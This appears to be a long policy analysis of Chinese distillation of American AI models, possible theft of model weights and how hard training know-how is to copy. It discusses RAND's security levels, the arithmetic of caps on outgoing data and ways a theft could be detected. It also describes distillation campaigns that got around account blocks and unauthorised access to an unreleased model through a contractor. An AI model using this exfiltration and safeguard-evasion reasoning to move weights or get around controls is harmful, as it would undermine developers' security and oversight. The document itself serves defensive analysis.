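16 million × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

32,000 million tokens × $15 per million = $480,000.

Both assumptions could be far off. Lambert estimates that the exchanges total 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, which would cost $2.25 million to $6 million at the same price. Resellers in China charge as little as a tenth of the official rate, which would reduce either bill.

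A frontier training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to CNAS, so $480,000 is less than half a percent of the cost of even a $100 million run. The 32 billion tokens equal about 0.2 percent of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, and Lambert's highest estimate equals 2.7 percent. Training V3 took about 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens. At that rate, one pass over 32 billion tokens would take fewer than 6,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $12,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed.

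The exchanges could not have replaced pretraining, but they could still be valuable. Paying experts for 16 million worked solutions, at an assumed $50 each, would cost $800 million. A developer would instead buy far fewer, generate more with its own model and keep those that passed a test. The value of Claude's answers depends on how much better they are than the solutions a developer could get this way.

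CNAS says that Lambert's estimate of the extracted tokens, even split among the three accused companies, would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". An equal split would give each company 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, about 8 to 21 times R1's 6.4 billion, or roughly one order of magnitude more. The companies' shares were also far from equal. MiniMax made about four-fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek made less than 1 percent. On Lambert's assumptions, DeepSeek's share would come to between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than R1's fine-tuning data. If DeepSeek depends heavily on American models, most of its distillation data must have come from companies other than Anthropic or from exchanges that Anthropic didn't detect.

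CNAS also argues from the companies' behaviour. They are capable firms in a highly competitive market, so distillation "would be a remarkable strategic error" if it weren't worthwhile. This is a good argument that distillation is worth more than it costs, but the cost is small. It would be sensible for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model to spend half a million, and put up with some trouble over blocked accounts, for a modest improvement in the model's coding.

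The study also cites Wang Xiang, a Fudan University researcher, who has said that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts", which CNAS takes to mean distillation. It also points to Epoch AI's tests of some openly available distilled models, which found meaningful gains on particular tests. Its other evidence is that China has few firms like America's Scale AI that supply expert-made training data, perhaps because developers get such data from American models. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* disputes the implication of that last point, arguing that supplying data is a low-margin business that is easy to enter, so Chinese firms will provide it once there is demand.

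The history of the capability gap doesn't show how much Chinese models owe to distillation. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 study by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), another Washington think tank, tracks the gap on Epoch's index. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 when R1 appeared in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by that November. Most of the catch-up period came before late 2024, the earliest date the agencies give for the campaigns, and the gap widened during the following months of alleged distillation. Earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and American companies' new reasoning models may explain the later widening. SCSP cautions that "convergence does not establish causation" and recognises genuine Chinese engineering gains.

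### What Chinese documents show

Reuters offered evidence that doesn't depend on American companies. In November 2026 it published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They show distillation moving from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, where software automates the process and specialists prepare the training material.

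Some of the evidence comes from the accused companies. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, refining and scoring the responses, and training smaller Qwen models on them. This is hard to reconcile with the commerce ministry's flat denial in July that Chinese companies had distilled American models.

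However, these papers disclose their methods openly, and the students that Reuters described were mostly small models for particular tasks. The papers don't show what went into Alibaba's best model. The Shanghai researchers who trained a Qwen model on o1's answers warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthrough.

Khaleej Times also reported that an American official familiar with talks between the two governments in Chengdu in July said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three sources were anonymous, and neither side offered a measurement.

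### The delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

Reuters reported on November 26, 2026, that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had fallen behind. One person familiar with the matter said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, so the delay seemed to offer a chance to see what happens when American companies make distillation harder. According to The Business Times, the same person said the new American rule on overseas computing could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

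Moonshot had the same two problems. It expected the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until around mid-2027, according to etnet's *路透：智譜、月之暗面或推遲發布旗艦模型，因美設芯片限制及防蒸餾措施*, a Chinese-language summary of the Reuters report. A person familiar with the company said safeguards against distillation had also slowed its work, and that Moonshot had started to distil models from Google and Meta because data from Anthropic and OpenAI was getting harder to obtain.

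Moonshot has denied that distillation explains its success. It told Chinese media that K3's improvements came from changes to the model's architecture, VOA reported. But an original architecture doesn't rule out a contribution from distilled data.

If a release slips after two obstacles appear at about the same time, the length of the delay can't show how much each contributed. A developer that loses computing power will be late even if distillation never mattered to it. A delay may also have ordinary causes. Training at a new scale often goes wrong, and Z.AI designed GLM-5.5 with roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the existing model behind its previous release.

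The computing rule took effect only on 19 November, so it probably explains less of the original slip than of the expected delay into 2027, unless suppliers had already begun to turn Z.AI away. The only evidence that distillation safeguards contributed to the original slip is one anonymous person's statement.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested to VOA that safeguards should slow the updates between flagships, which mostly involve repeating post-training, while a shortage of computing power should delay the big pretraining runs behind the flagships. Z.AI released an update between flagships, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and said that a new design let it match models about three or four times its size. If that is true, safeguards hadn't stopped Z.AI from improving an existing model, though it could have collected the training data months earlier.

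Making Claude harder to distil doesn't end distillation, as Moonshot's turn to Google and Meta shows. A developer can move to the next-best teacher, which may be Chinese. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, expects open-weight models to be used increasingly as teachers, which would remove the need to query Claude or GPT. CNAS worries about this too, because once one Chinese company has learned something from an American model and published its own weights, the others can learn it from that company's model.

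### What would settle it

The direct test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, once with distilled data and once without. According to CNAS, no outsider can do this because it would require the developer's base model, its private training data, the distilled answers scattered across American companies' records, and hundreds of millions of dollars for the training runs. Comparing test scores can't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in software engineering than on abstract puzzles, but this could be because of distillation or because Chinese companies put their limited resources into the skills that customers pay for.

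A smaller experiment is feasible. With Anthropic's permission, researchers could post-train three copies of one open-weight base model, the first on Claude's answers, the second on answers from a good open model, and the third on its own answers after they had been checked. If the first copy did much better than the other two, access to American models would be a large advantage even to a developer that already has every lawful alternative. The result might not hold for the largest models, and the experiment would have to be repeated as methods change. It would still measure the benefit of distillation much more directly than a count of exchanges does.

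Records from inside a Chinese company would be better evidence. Moonshot's records could show how much K3 owes to distillation if they listed its training data, the share that came from Claude, and the results of any tests of training without Claude's data. Developers routinely run such tests to decide which data to keep.

Without those records, the best evidence may come from comparing companies. Interconnected predicts that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback and hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies with plenty of their own data. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges suggest that at least one large company finds American answers useful anyway. Alibaba and Moonshot also rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers, according to the consultant Paul Triolo, while DeepSeek and Z.AI have been working with Huawei to train on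 Chinese chips. DeepSeek may therefore be the most informative to watch. If its updates get worse as American safeguards improve, while its supply of chips stays about the same, the loss of distilled data would be a likely explanation.

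## Have model weights been stolen, and what would a thief gain?

Someone who stole a model's weights would have the model itself, but as of early December 2026 no Chinese actor had been publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a frontier American model. In their September advisory, the American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which gives a developer a model's answers but not its weights. The files that Linwei Ding copied from Google described its AI chips and the software that runs its data centres. Mahmood claims that insiders believe foreign states regularly steal weights, but that belief isn't evidence of any particular theft.

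The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, security companies and AI developers. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. To use invented numbers, suppose a reader who accepts their account starts out 30 percent confident that China has stolen a frontier model, and thinks that one such theft in ten would become public. Hearing of no theft should then lower that confidence only to about 28 percent (0.27 ÷ 0.97).

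### Leaks and break-ins so far

RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began offering it to approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed copy of one of its older models. Both models seem to have been leaked by people the developer had trusted with a copy, rather than stolen by a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI and Anthropic don't give customers copies of their best models, so a similar leak would have to come from their own staff or from a supplier such as a cloud company.

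The best-known break-in at a leading American developer happened in early 2023, when a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. A 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, says the breach exposed details of how the company designed its AI systems. The New York Times, which revealed the incident in July 2024, reported that the hacker had read an online forum where employees discussed their work but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The hacker therefore got some know-how but no weights. OpenAI's executives believed he was a private individual without ties to a foreign government, and they told neither the public nor the FBI. OpenAI kept this lesser breach quiet for more than a year, which is another reason not to treat the absence of announced weight thefts as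 strong evidence that none has happened.

Anthropic had three lapses in the spring of 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an article that calls for stronger protection of AI companies' internal models. In one, in March, a badly configured publishing system revealed information about the Mythos Preview model earlier than Anthropic intended. In another, later that month, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code. Claude Code runs on the customer's computer and sends requests to a model on Anthropic's servers, so its source code can show a competitor how Anthropic built the product but does not contain the model's weights.

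The third lapse came in April, on the day Anthropic launched its limited release of Mythos Preview. A group of unauthorised users reached the model itself through access the company had given to a contractor. Such access lets people put questions to the model, which is much less than having its weights. Nothing in the article connects the group to China, but the incident shows that a foreign agency might be able to try a withheld model without stealing its weights.

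These incidents don't show how often Chinese hackers target AI developers. The Cipher Brief cites a CrowdStrike finding that China-related hacking rose by 150 percent in 2024, and that some sectors faced three times as many attacks as the year before. Those figures support the view that Chinese operations are growing, but they cover many kinds of victims, so we can't use them to estimate how often hackers attack OpenAI or Google, or how often they succeed.

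### RAND's five levels

Much of the debate about AI companies' security uses a scale that RAND published in 2024. RAND's researchers listed 38 ways an attacker might reach a model's weights, including digital, physical and human methods, and asked experts how feasible each was for attackers of different ability. They described five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the attackers it should usually stop.

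| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Encrypted weights, a second login check, software updates within about two weeks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, tests by an outside security company |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Staff can use the weights without being able to read or copy them |
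| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading intelligence services | Hardware that limits outgoing data, four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network, except those in use for customers, and eight layers of defence |

China could fall into either of the last two rows. RAND estimates that each leading cyber power can carry out more than a hundred operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, while the last row covers only the handful that a state gives its highest priority. So the security level an American developer needs depends partly on how badly Beijing wants the developer's model. If Lohn is right that China had limited incentives to steal AI until recently, SL4 might once have been enough. A model that can find unknown flaws in foreign networks is much more likely to be one of those top priorities.

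RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Its experts agreed about the lower levels but not about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. Given this disagreement, a company's security level is a rough guide to its safety and can't be used to estimate the odds that a particular attack would succeed.

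The scale is also somewhat out of date. To meet SL3, a company must install critical updates within two days on staff devices and within seven days on the systems that serve customers. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the average time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours by 2026, probably in part because of AI automation. A seven-day deadline was very safe at the 2022 average, but at the 2026 average it leaves an attacker most of a week to act. SL3 also requires a second, independent layer of defence, so a flaw in one program would not be enough to reach the weights. Still, a company that did everything RAND recommended for SL3 in 2024 would probably be less secure now than RAND's experts expected.

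### How limits on outgoing data work

The size of the weights gives the defender an advantage, because a large file takes time to move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time to send it out depends on the speed of the connection:

8 trillion bits ÷ 100 million bits per second = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

8 trillion bits ÷ 1 million bits per second = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days

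A thief could finish over a weekend at the higher speed, but at the lower one would have to avoid notice for three months while security staff looked for that sort of steady outflow. If today's leading models take up several terabytes, as Toner estimates, both times would multiply.

RAND suggests much tighter limits. Its example for SL4 is a hardware-enforced cap that limits all outgoing data to 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, so a complete copy would take 20 years to steal. But RAND warns that a model compressed to four bits per parameter can still perform decently. (The copy of Mistral's model that leaked in 2024 was compressed in this way.) That would halve the one-byte file and cut the time to ten years. A thief might also settle for part of the model or find other savings. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the size of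 the file. At a tenth, the theft would take two years, by which time the model would be obsolete.

Such a limit is difficult because companies earn money from a model by sending out data. At roughly four bytes of text per token, a limit of 5 percent of a terabyte a year allows 12.5 billion tokens, or about 400 a second. That would serve perhaps ten customers at a time at 40 tokens a second each. Anthropic says Alibaba alone made nearly 3 million exchanges with Claude on its busiest day. If each reply averaged 2,000 tokens, Alibaba would have used up a year's allowance in about two days at that rate.

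This conflict probably explains why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about such limits. Some called them incredibly useful and said they need not interfere much with legitimate work, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm it. Both may be right about different copies of a model. A strict cap can work for a research copy that forty people use, or for a model that the company has not released. For a copy that serves the public, a developer can restrict the output to text and watch for anything that doesn't look like an answer, as RAND recommends at SL3, but it can't rely on a slow connection.

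Limits also work better against one disloyal employee than against an intruder who controls many accounts. RAND gives the example of a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with no more than 50 researchers. One researcher would need 83 years to send out a terabyte, while an intruder using all 50 accounts would need only 20 months. Network limits also can't stop someone from carrying a copy out of the building, so RAND's upper levels include guards, searches and a ban on unauthorised devices.

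### What the companies say, and what outsiders can check

Anthropic uses limits of this kind. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes controls on outgoing data and a rule that only approved programs may run. The rule is one of the SL4 measures, but the data controls fall short of SL4 because Anthropic enforces them in the network and not in hardware. The article reports some evidence that OpenAI is taking similar steps, though OpenAI has published less about them.

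Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims to be safe from China's best hackers. In 2025, Anthropic's security standard for its more capable models covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and broad, untargeted hacking by states. It did not cover sophisticated insiders or a state that developed new techniques to attack Anthropic in particular. According to Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Anthropic acknowledged in an August 2026 risk report that its protections against both were still insufficient, and said it didn't believe any leading developer had reached the required level. This admission is more informative than most company security statements because it goes against Anthropic's interest.

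Gupta was summarising a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026, which said that security reviews had placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3. The report relied on two unnamed people for this, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the companies' practices, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Some months earlier, *Closing the AI Security Gap* had put frontier companies at roughly SL3. A former member of Anthropic's security team made a similar complaint in a talk titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, though he thought the problem could be solved.

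These judgments agree fairly well, but none is a published audit. RAND says its levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so no body certifies that a company has reached SL3. Two reviewers could reasonably disagree about a company that had adopted most of the measures. In April 2026 Senator Jim Banks wrote to nine company heads, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). He asked whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they had policies for notifying the government of threats, but they could answer truthfully without letting anyone test their answers.

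Rosen said that stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to the weights, which could slow the development of new models. This is part of the reason the companies have not gone further. A developer that accepts the delay while its rivals don't may lose its lead, and the benefit of preventing a theft is hard to show to investors. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

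### Why unreleased models matter most

The Cipher Brief argues that the most valuable targets are models that the public hasn't seen. Companies test and use their best models internally before releasing them, and they never release some of them. Besides its uses in hacking, a stolen internal model could help the Chinese military, which already uses American open models. It could also speed up Chinese AI research by doing some of the work or producing training data. The article warns that hackers might come to know more about these models than American national security officials do.

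A thief might also prefer an internal version of a model to the one the public can use. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes "helpful-only" versions without the usual safeguards, which staff use for safety tests, and versions that developers have trained to be as dangerous as possible to see how much harm they could do. According to the article, a company may never assess the risks of some of these versions because it doesn't plan to release them. In its safety framework, OpenAI promises extra security for internal models only if they have reached, or are likely to reach, its "Critical" level of capability. The missing safeguards probably don't add much to the value of such a model, since anyone who holds the weights of an ordinary version can train most of the safeguards away. The extra training in dangerous skills would be harder to reproduce.

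In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected AI systems to become able to do AI research themselves, after which progress would accelerate sharply. He argued that if China stole the weights of such a system at that point, it could start its own acceleration at once, however far behind it had been. He thought that AI companies protected their secrets no better than ordinary start-ups did. Proper security would take years to build, he argued, so they had to begin long before such a system existed. At the time, he worried even more about leaks of training methods than about the theft of weights.

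His argument depends on how much AI systems can speed up research and on what else that research needs. Researchers have to test new ideas by training models, which takes many chips. If chips are the main constraint, a stolen model that can do AI research would be much less useful in China than in the United States, but if the constraint is good ideas, the theft could remove most of the American lead. In August 2026 the Office of Senator Banks (2026) asked when companies expected AI to accelerate research substantially, and how difficult it would be for China to steal the weights of the most powerful undisclosed models. The answer to the first question largely determines how much the second matters.

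A more immediate concern arose in December, when American officials disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break some of the encryption protecting financial systems, communications and national security information, Gupta reported. The National Security Agency called the companies' discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, although its joint statement with other officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread. The agency also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it later. A spy service with a large store of such data would have an obvious motive to steal the means of decrypting it. But it might not need the weights, because a mathematical discovery can fit in a document too short for any limit on outgoing data to stop.

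### How long stolen weights stay valuable

The main argument against worrying about theft is that models go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. If a Chinese developer can expect to match a released model on its own in seven months, stealing it would save at most about seven months. A thief who began on the day of release and needed 93 days to move the file would have only about four months left. Someone who stole Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in June 2026 would have had little advantage left by July, when Moonshot announced K3, an open model that rivalled it.

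This argument is strong for a commercial thief who wants a competitive product, but weaker for an intelligence service, which may need only a few months with a model that is better than anything its targets use for defence. Access to a foreign network can last for years after the model that helped obtain it is obsolete, and decrypted messages can also remain valuable. If the model is still secret when it is stolen, the thief can have it before the seven months start.

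RAND notes that an attacker might also infer a model's architecture from the structure of its weights. This could help engineers design their own models, though they would still lack the training recipe.

### Whether a thief could run the model

China's shortage of advanced chips would seriously hinder a company that wanted to sell access to a stolen copy of Claude to millions of people, but would hardly affect an intelligence agency with a few hundred users. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model just fits into the memory of a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Any large intelligence service could afford such a server, even at the inflated prices in mainland China.

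A Chinese developer could also distil the stolen model, training smaller models on its outputs so that they need fewer chips to run. The Cipher Brief calls this "take and transfer". It would work better than distilling Claude through an account, because the developer would see the reasoning that American companies hide and the probability of every possible next word, and the American company could not close the account or tamper with the answers.

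How many chips would this take? Suppose the model uses 100 billion of its parameters for each token, which requires about 200 billion calculations, and that the thief wants 100 billion tokens of training data, more than 15 times what DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. That comes to 2 × 10²² calculations. An H200 can do about 10¹⁵ a second at best, and perhaps a tenth of that in practice when generating text. Then

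2 × 10²² ÷ 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 56,000 chip-hours.

Eight servers with a total of 64 chips would finish in a little over five weeks. That is about 2 percent of the chip time DeepSeek reported for training V3. A less efficient system or a larger model might need several times as much, but this would still be a modest project for a Chinese laboratory. The chip shortage therefore protects the American companies' market much better than their models' abilities.

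### Whether distillation makes theft unnecessary

For most Chinese companies, distillation is probably a better option than stealing weights. It costs little compared with a training run, and a company that gets caught usually loses some accounts. Theft requires a skilled team and possibly a recruited insider, and it exposes everyone involved to prosecution for a serious crime. The thief also could not easily sell the stolen model, because the American developer might recognise it.

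The volume of distillation also suggests that the companies involved don't have the weights. Anthropic counted nearly 200 million exchanges by Chinese developers up to September 2026, and they would have little reason to route so many requests through disguised accounts if they could run the same model themselves. This is much weaker evidence about whether the Ministry of State Security has the weights. An intelligence service with a copy of Claude would have good reason to keep it from Alibaba and Moonshot, since a commercial product that resembled it too closely could reveal the theft.

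A distiller needs access to the teacher model, however much money it has. While Anthropic withheld Mythos, only someone who found a way in through an authorised user could have distilled it. Toner therefore treats intrusion and insiders as separate threats and warns against seeing distillation as the only one. The incentive to steal weights should be strongest when a model is much better than anything available in China, useful to a government and closed to outsiders. Few models have met all three conditions, and most that have are recent.

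### How anyone would find out

If a Chinese company published a model made from stolen weights, the American developer could probably tell. Developers start training from random numbers, so two separately trained models don't end up with matching weights. Further training changes a model's weights only slightly, so a lightly altered copy would still closely resemble the original. Anthropic can privately compare Claude's weights with those of any open Chinese model, and it has a strong incentive to do so. It has accused several Chinese developers of distillation but has not publicly accused any of them of copying weights, which is modest evidence that their open models are not altered copies of Claude. Comparing weights would not expose a company that had used stolen weights only to train a separate model, because the new model's weights would not resemble the stolen ones.

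If a stolen copy stays inside a Chinese ministry, evidence of the theft would have to come from elsewhere. American intelligence might intercept a reference to it, or a defector might describe it. Officials may already know whether weights have been stolen and not have disclosed it, since RAND's experts were referring to attacks they knew of when they said that the public never hears of most state attacks. A criminal case would give the public better evidence, because prosecutors would have to show what the defendant took and the defence could challenge it, but a trial is unlikely if the accused stays in China.

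The developers' records could also reveal a theft. An independent team with full access could examine who had opened the weights, how many copies existed and how much data had left each system. An unexplained transfer of a terabyte would be close to proof of theft. Finding nothing suspicious would be less conclusive, because a skilled intruder may alter the records or use a route that nobody recorded. But if a hardware device that intruders could not reprogram had limited the data leaving over a connection to 5 percent of the size of the weights in a year, investigators could rule out the theft of a complete copy over that connection during that year without trusting the logs.

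## Can training know-how be stolen, or must people bring it?

In 2023 a hacker read OpenAI's internal messages and obtained know-how but no model weights. How much such material could help a Chinese developer depends on how much of the skill of training a model is written down. An intruder can copy files in a night, but to get the knowledge engineers haven't written down, a developer has to hire them or spend years learning it.

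### What fits in a file

Much of the know-how has to be written down, because computers do the training and need exact instructions. A data recipe might call for making a fifth of the training text computer code, using the best sources three times, and putting difficult mathematics near the end. A rival that obtains those few lines can apply them to its own data at once. The training code and its settings are also files, as were the documents on chips and data-centre software that Linwei Ding copied from Google.

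Experiment logs can be even more useful, because they show what didn't work. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory spends $500,000 testing each of 200 ideas, $100 million in all, and finds that ten of them help. A rival with the log could check those ten for $5 million and skip the rest. Results from one company's data and chips don't always hold on another's, but even a log of a few pages could save a rival a lot of money.

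Engineers need tacit knowledge when a training run goes wrong. During a run, they monitor the "loss", which measures how badly the model predicts the training text. The loss should fall gradually, but sometimes it jumps. The cause could be a broken chip, a batch of corrupted data or a setting that changes the weights too fast. Waiting wastes days of work by thousands of chips if the model doesn't recover, but returning to an earlier saved copy too readily throws away good progress. Someone who has watched many runs may guess right without being able to explain why.

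In 2022, Meta published the logbook its engineers kept while training OPT-175B, a large language model. It records many restarts, some after hardware failures and others because the training had become unstable. The logbook shows what the engineers did each time, but often not why they chose it over the alternatives. DeepSeek said in its technical report on V3 that its training run had no irrecoverable jumps in the loss and never had to return to an earlier saved copy of the model. If that is accurate, at least one Chinese team was good at keeping a training run stable by the end of 2024.

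### Copying the atomic bomb

The classic study of tacit knowledge in a secret technology, MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), argues that designing a nuclear bomb depends on skills that no document fully contains. If every designer retired without training a successor, a later generation would have to reinvent much of the work, even with the old drawings. The paper compares these skills to riding a bicycle, which most people can do but can't put into words.

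Part of their evidence is that physicists badly underestimated the original project. The basic idea of the bomb was in place by early 1943, and Robert Oppenheimer had thought that three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could deal with the theoretical problems. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, according to the version of the study that MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996). Most of the extra work was making things the physicists had assumed would be easy to make.

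The Soviet Union tried to copy the American bomb from documents alone. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description. The Soviet project still took four years after receiving them, slightly longer than the American project had taken. Its chief designer, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people and had to justify the request, but ended up needing many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not much reduced the experimental work. It did give the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer designs at once.

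Britain had people as well as information. About twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them wrote a manual from memory so that the new British project would not have to repeat the work. They knew what the finished bomb should look like, but often not how to make its parts. Building the bomb took five years. In 1944 the British had planned for an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by the start of 1952 they had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

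These dates don't measure tacit knowledge very well, because both countries also had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material, which takes years however much the designers know. The British had the experienced people and still took longer than the Soviets, probably because Stalin gave his project enormous priority while the British project struggled to get staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the foreign programmes' first tests all seem to have succeeded, which counts against the strongest version of their view.

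They also concede two points that matter a great deal for AI. A successful programme shows others that the task is possible and roughly how hard it is, and newcomers can bring useful skills from related industries. OpenAI's preview of its o1 model in September 2024 showed competitors that training a model to reason at length paid off, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Releasing the preview would have revealed this even if OpenAI had kept every document secret.

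### Why stolen aircraft designs were not enough

Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, extend the argument to modern weapons in general. They argue that weapons have become so much more complex that copying them is harder than it was a century ago, despite globalisation and better communications. Scholars of international relations had often assumed that a country could catch up with its rivals cheaply by copying them. Gilli and Gilli test their claim on the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War and on China's efforts to copy American stealth fighters.

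Whoever steals a technology still needs laboratories, test ranges and specialists to use it. The Gillis gave several examples in *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (The Washington Post, 2019). The Soviet Union obtained plans of the supersonic airliner Concorde in the 1960s and 1970s, but its metallurgy wasn't good enough to reproduce what they described. An error of a tenth of a millimetre in one part can make a jet engine stall. Even the original maker can lose the skill. When the US Navy began refurbishing its Trident missile warheads in the 1990s, nobody could reproduce a 1980s material called Fogbank, because the people who had made it had left without recording how. Recovering the process took more than a decade and $69 million.

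Stealth technology is a closer parallel to AI, because much of the science behind it was public. In 1962 a Soviet physicist published a journal article on how to reduce radar reflections, and American professors have published on the subject since the 1980s. Russia and China also examined the wreck of an American stealth aircraft lost over Serbia. Yet The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) judged the United States still unrivalled in the field. The former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors made the general point that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen" (quoted in War on the Rocks).

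China has made much progress since the Gillis wrote. By 2025 it was producing about 120 J-20 stealth fighters a year, almost three times as many advanced fighters as the US Air Force was buying, according to a British think tank's estimate in 19FortyFive's *Not So Mighty Dragon*. Their engines may still last only a quarter as long as Western ones. A GE Aerospace executive quoted in 19FortyFive's *China’s 6th Generation ‘NGAD’ Stealth Fighters Have an Engine Problem* says China is catching up quickly, and credits its scale and engineering talent as well as lawful technology transfer and espionage. The difficulty of copying seems to have delayed China by many years without stopping it. In AI, even a short delay would be useful, because a model can go out of date within a year.

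### Why AI is easier to copy than a jet engine

Some of the obstacles that the Gillis describe don't apply to software. Someone who steals an engine drawing still needs the furnace that makes the turbine blades, but a stolen training program will run as it did for its owner if the thief has similar chips and data. Engineers can also try a stolen method on a small model and know within days whether it helps, while building and testing a new engine takes far longer.

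AI developers also publish a lot. Moonshot described the main changes in K3's design before it released the model, and American companies can use those changes just as Chinese companies use American papers. Researchers often change employers, and many at competing laboratories studied together. A method one company keeps secret may therefore reach its rivals within months without anyone copying a file.

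The Gillis found that stolen information helps most when a country is "almost there" and has only a few problems left to solve, which fits the study of East German espionage. The best Chinese AI developers are in that position. But they are also the most likely to find the same method themselves a few months later, so a theft would often save them only those months.

AI is still hard to copy at the largest scale. Some faults appear only when tens of thousands of chips work together, and nobody can rehearse them on a hundred. Few people have managed such a run, and each run can take months, so experience builds up slowly. Training code also has to fit the hardware. Google wrote much of its software for its own chips, and a Chinese developer would have to rework it for Nvidia's or Huawei's. Leading American developers don't train their models on Huawei chips, so they have no private logs that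 would tell a Chinese engineer how to keep thousands of those chips running together. As Chinese companies move to domestic hardware, they will have to learn more of this for themselves. (Chipmaking itself is much more like jet engines.)

### Writing down what engineers know

Carter's remark depends on tacit knowledge staying unwritten. Lohn pointed out that companies are now writing more of it down so that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) can use it. He told the congressional commission that China has gained from stealing blueprints but would gain more from the knowledge needed to turn them into working systems.

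An AI agent that monitors a training run overnight must choose whether to wait or go back to a saved copy of the model when the loss jumps, so its developer has to give it instructions or examples. The simplest source of examples is the record of what experienced engineers did in earlier runs and the messages they sent each other at the time. Although no single message explains how a good engineer decides, another AI system might learn to make similar decisions from thousands of recorded ones.

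If a developer trained its internal model on such records, the weights would contain some of the engineers' skill. A thief who took the weights would get the model's help with training the next one, even though the file contains no list of methods. That would weaken one of the main arguments that stolen weights can't give a rival the ability to build a successor.

Lohn gave no example of anyone stealing this kind of record, and instructions written for an agent may leave out what matters most. Still, his argument that the risk is growing means that the nuclear and aircraft cases, in which the best engineers' judgment mostly stayed in their heads, may be a poor guide to how hard AI companies' know-how will be to steal in a few years.

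Lohn also worries about "memory palaces", his term for collections of all the conversations a person has had with an AI system, kept so that the system can refer to them later. Some of these conversations cover subjects that people once discussed only with a therapist or a spouse. An intelligence service that stole a researcher's collection could learn what he works on, whether he is unhappy in his job, and what he wants to keep private.

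### The Thousand Talents Program and its successors

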